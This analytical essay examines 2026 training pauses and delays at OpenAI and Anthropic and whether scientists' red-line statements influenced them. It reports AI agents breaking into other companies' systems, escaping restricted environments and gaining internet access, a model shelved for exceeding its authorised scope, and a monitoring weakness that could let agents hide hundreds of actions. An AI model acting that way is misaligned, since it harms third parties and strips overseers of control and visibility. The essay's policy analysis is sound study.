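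AI agents evidently entered other people's systems without permission repeatedly. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed another case in September. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

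On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might have cyber capabilities at the "Critical" level, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. It moved all work on Astra into more secure research environments. It later rated the model Critical and released it in September with restricted functions.

The restriction did change how OpenAI used Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) But allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power for this work, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

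OpenAI concluded that when new controls arrive, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This is a problem for any red line that applies to a single model, because the company may stop work on that model and use the same machines to train others, which may acquire the same abilities.

Astra also illustrates the difference between a company threshold and the scientists' prohibition. OpenAI kept the ability that the Beijing text would rule out, controlled who could use it, and then sold the model.

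### Weapons and deception

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the first of the company's chemical and biological weapons thresholds but not the second, so Anthropic could release it with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's lower threshold refers to significant help for people with basic technical training, and the Beijing line refers to a substantial increase in ability. The two seem very similar, so a model above the lower threshold is arguably over the Beijing line too. But developers often treat a threshold as reached when they can't rule out that a model has reached it, and a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may give nobody any real help. Still, Anthropic's own finding gave critics grounds to argue that it had released a model the scientists would have prohibited.

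Anthropic also postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It separately delayed the full internal use of an advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring. The postponed launches count as a constraint, and the misuse concern behind them is close to the subject of two of the Beijing red lines.

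The most relevant case for deception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But the Beijing line on deception covers only misleading people about the other four lines. A model can exceed its instructions openly, and the reported reason doesn't establish that this one hid anything.

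Evidence about monitoring is closer to what the scientists had in mind. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. A developer that can't see what its agents are doing can't know whether they are deceiving it, which makes a clean test result less reliable.

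OpenAI's own exercise that autumn was more reassuring. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it had found no trivial way for agents to get online "while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim is limited, because a more capable agent might find a non-trivial way.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main interruptions, with the date and reason for each. "Pretraining" is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, when it learns from a large body of data.

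| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped or postponed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late July to early August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, still on hold on 18 August | The incident, early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, and rapid internal progress |
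| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, moved to January 2027 at the earliest | A higher standard of safety and security; no incident |

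Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, around the time it disclosed its own models' break-ins.

None of these was a complete stop. In August, OpenAI said it was temporarily slowing "the pace of scaling", and it continued smaller training runs while the largest was on hold. The September pause covered internal use as well as training, but it lasted 11 days. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its delay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

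Some of these responses still count as evidence of constraint because the companies changed their plans. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but didn't. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and changed the date. It had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If this was the same delay, the disclosure is unusually good evidence of it, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus.

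### Why the companies stopped

Companies most often cited incidents as the reason for pausing. OpenAI attributed both of its general pauses to agents escaping their restricted environments. The timing supports this explanation, because the Beijing statement had been public for more than two years by July 2026, and the new development that month was that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

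Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the delay of the August run to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The delay is evidence that a company's own rule can affect its research. It doesn't show that the scientists supplied the rule, because OpenAI wrote the framework before they met in Beijing.

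Neither company named government pressure as a cause of a pause, but it may have contributed to Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new laws, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January. A firm that expects regulation may adopt some of the likely rules early to show that they are workable or to influence their content.

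Staff may have had more influence than the official explanations suggest. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in the week of Amodei's September essay. According to Prothom Alo, he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei links his central phrase, "pacing the frontier", to an open letter of that name by AI company staff. But he doesn't present the resignation or the letter as his reason for acting.

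Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a prominent signatory of the Global Call. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he published an essay in September describing the growing dangers of faster AI progress. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. This is the closest known connection between a red-line statement and a senior decision-maker at a company that paused.

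The connection is still weak. The July pause came before Pachocki's essay, and the September pause followed a new incident. He may have pressed for either or both in private. Even if he did, the Global Call might have had no effect on him, because people usually sign statements they already agree with. It could also have helped him by showing that colleagues at other companies shared his view, or by publicly committing him to a position he would find awkward to abandon. His public actions are consistent with all of these possibilities.

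In their explanations, the companies give little credit to scientists' signed statements. OpenAI's account of its research and pauses mentions neither IDAIS nor the Global Call. Amodei says he wants a slower pace because of AI's growing part in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He mentions the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause only to say that the idea made little sense then. He argues that models were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time.

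The statements may have influenced companies that never credited them. A company has good reasons not to, since executives who cited the Beijing list as their reason for one pause would invite questions about every other model that came near its red lines. The influence could also be indirect. An engineer might read a statement and propose a test that later shows a model is unsafe. The company would truthfully give the test result as its reason for stopping, and perhaps nobody there would remember where the idea for the test came from.

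OpenAI would have had strong reasons to pause even if nobody had ever drawn up a red line. After July, it had agents it couldn't contain, compromised research infrastructure and an angry victim. It would therefore be wrong to credit the scientists with the pause just because it concerned one of the subjects of their statements.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because no incident forced it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's assurance that there had been neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred. Slower influences could have played a larger part, including staff opinion, expected laws, the example of OpenAI's troubles and perhaps the scientists' arguments. But the absence of an incident isn't evidence that any of them did, and Amodei's own account mentions only the higher standard.

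### Amodei's call and the outside evaluators

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that the steps need not come strictly in order.

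Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second depends on its competitors and also on government support, because some forms of coordination could break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The third step depends on the US and Chinese governments. Most of the September call therefore depended on others, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February not to pause if it lacked a significant lead. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, which said Anthropic would host the evaluators but the rest had to apply across the industry.

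Anthropic's evaluator pledge is unconditional, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, evaluators can enter Anthropic's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They can also publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

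These evaluators can only report what they see, whereas a bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator with power to act. Their access alone therefore doesn't meet the test of constraint. It could still make other promises much easier to check, because an evaluator can report seeing a training run start early or staff switch off a safeguard.

There are already some signs that outsiders will publish unwelcome results. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. In November, two months after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they found at OpenAI.

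Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the pledge excellent but writes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that outside tests and audits will achieve much unless somebody must act on the results. Both criticisms seem right, and the second would apply even if evaluators had full access.

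### The delay and the fourteen-day wait

Anthropic went further in November by postponing its next pretraining run from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the purpose is to better protect model weights and improve alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

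Unlike the September proposals, the delay did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic changed its own training schedule without asking OpenAI or Google to do the same, so the call did constrain this one run. But Anthropic chose that constraint and can end it at any time.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models, if they kept advancing during the delay. But if METR is right that Anthropic's development has doubled in speed, the other 46 weeks of the year now bring as much progress as 92 weeks did a year ago. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks,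 which it didn't, it would still be advancing much faster than before.

Investors don't appear to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which it had sold to the public eleven days earlier, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The delay may not have caused the rise, since the essay also described how quickly Claude was writing software to replace outside products. But this case doesn't support the fear that markets will punish any company that slows down.

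The other new measure directly addresses self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use it for security and safety research if they have found it safe for internal use. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

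In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. The voluntary waits would then add 84 days in total, and the legal version would add between 360 and 540. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and the voluntary waits fall far short of that. Even these totals overstate the benefit, because researchers could use the previous model to keep improving the next one while they waited.

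The wait resembles the Beijing line in that it keeps a new model from improving its successors until people have had time to study it, so any human approval can be better informed. But Anthropic's restriction expires after two weeks, while the scientists wanted approval every time.

Amodei also asks for laws that seem similar to what the Oxford and Venice scientists called for. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. An authority could block training or release if the risks were unacceptable or if safety had not kept up with capability. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has published no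 threshold for that promise, so the company alone would decide when it applied.

### Safety spending and the one-third demand

The Beijing signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July. That share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach one third.

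Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If safety work took 6% of that, it cost about $360 million, while a third would have been almost $2 billion. These figures are rough because they apply one week's percentage to six months of spending, and the total includes internal uses that aren't research.

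Computing power is also only part of a research budget. Safety researchers may spend much of their time reading a model's outputs or designing tests, which need more people than machines, so safety's share of salaries could be well above 6%. The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. Anthropic could raise it by including all its security work, and much alignment research also makes a model more useful to customers. A company that wanted to reach one third could close some of the gap by relabelling existing work as safety.

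The July estimate predates the transfer of staff and the delayed training run, so the share may have risen since. OpenAI's figures show how quickly priorities can change after an accident. Between 20 July and 6 August, tests of safety and security improvements took most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments, far more than the scientists' third. But this was one category of work during an emergency, when OpenAI had sharply reduced its training, so it is weak evidence of how the company divides its annual budget.
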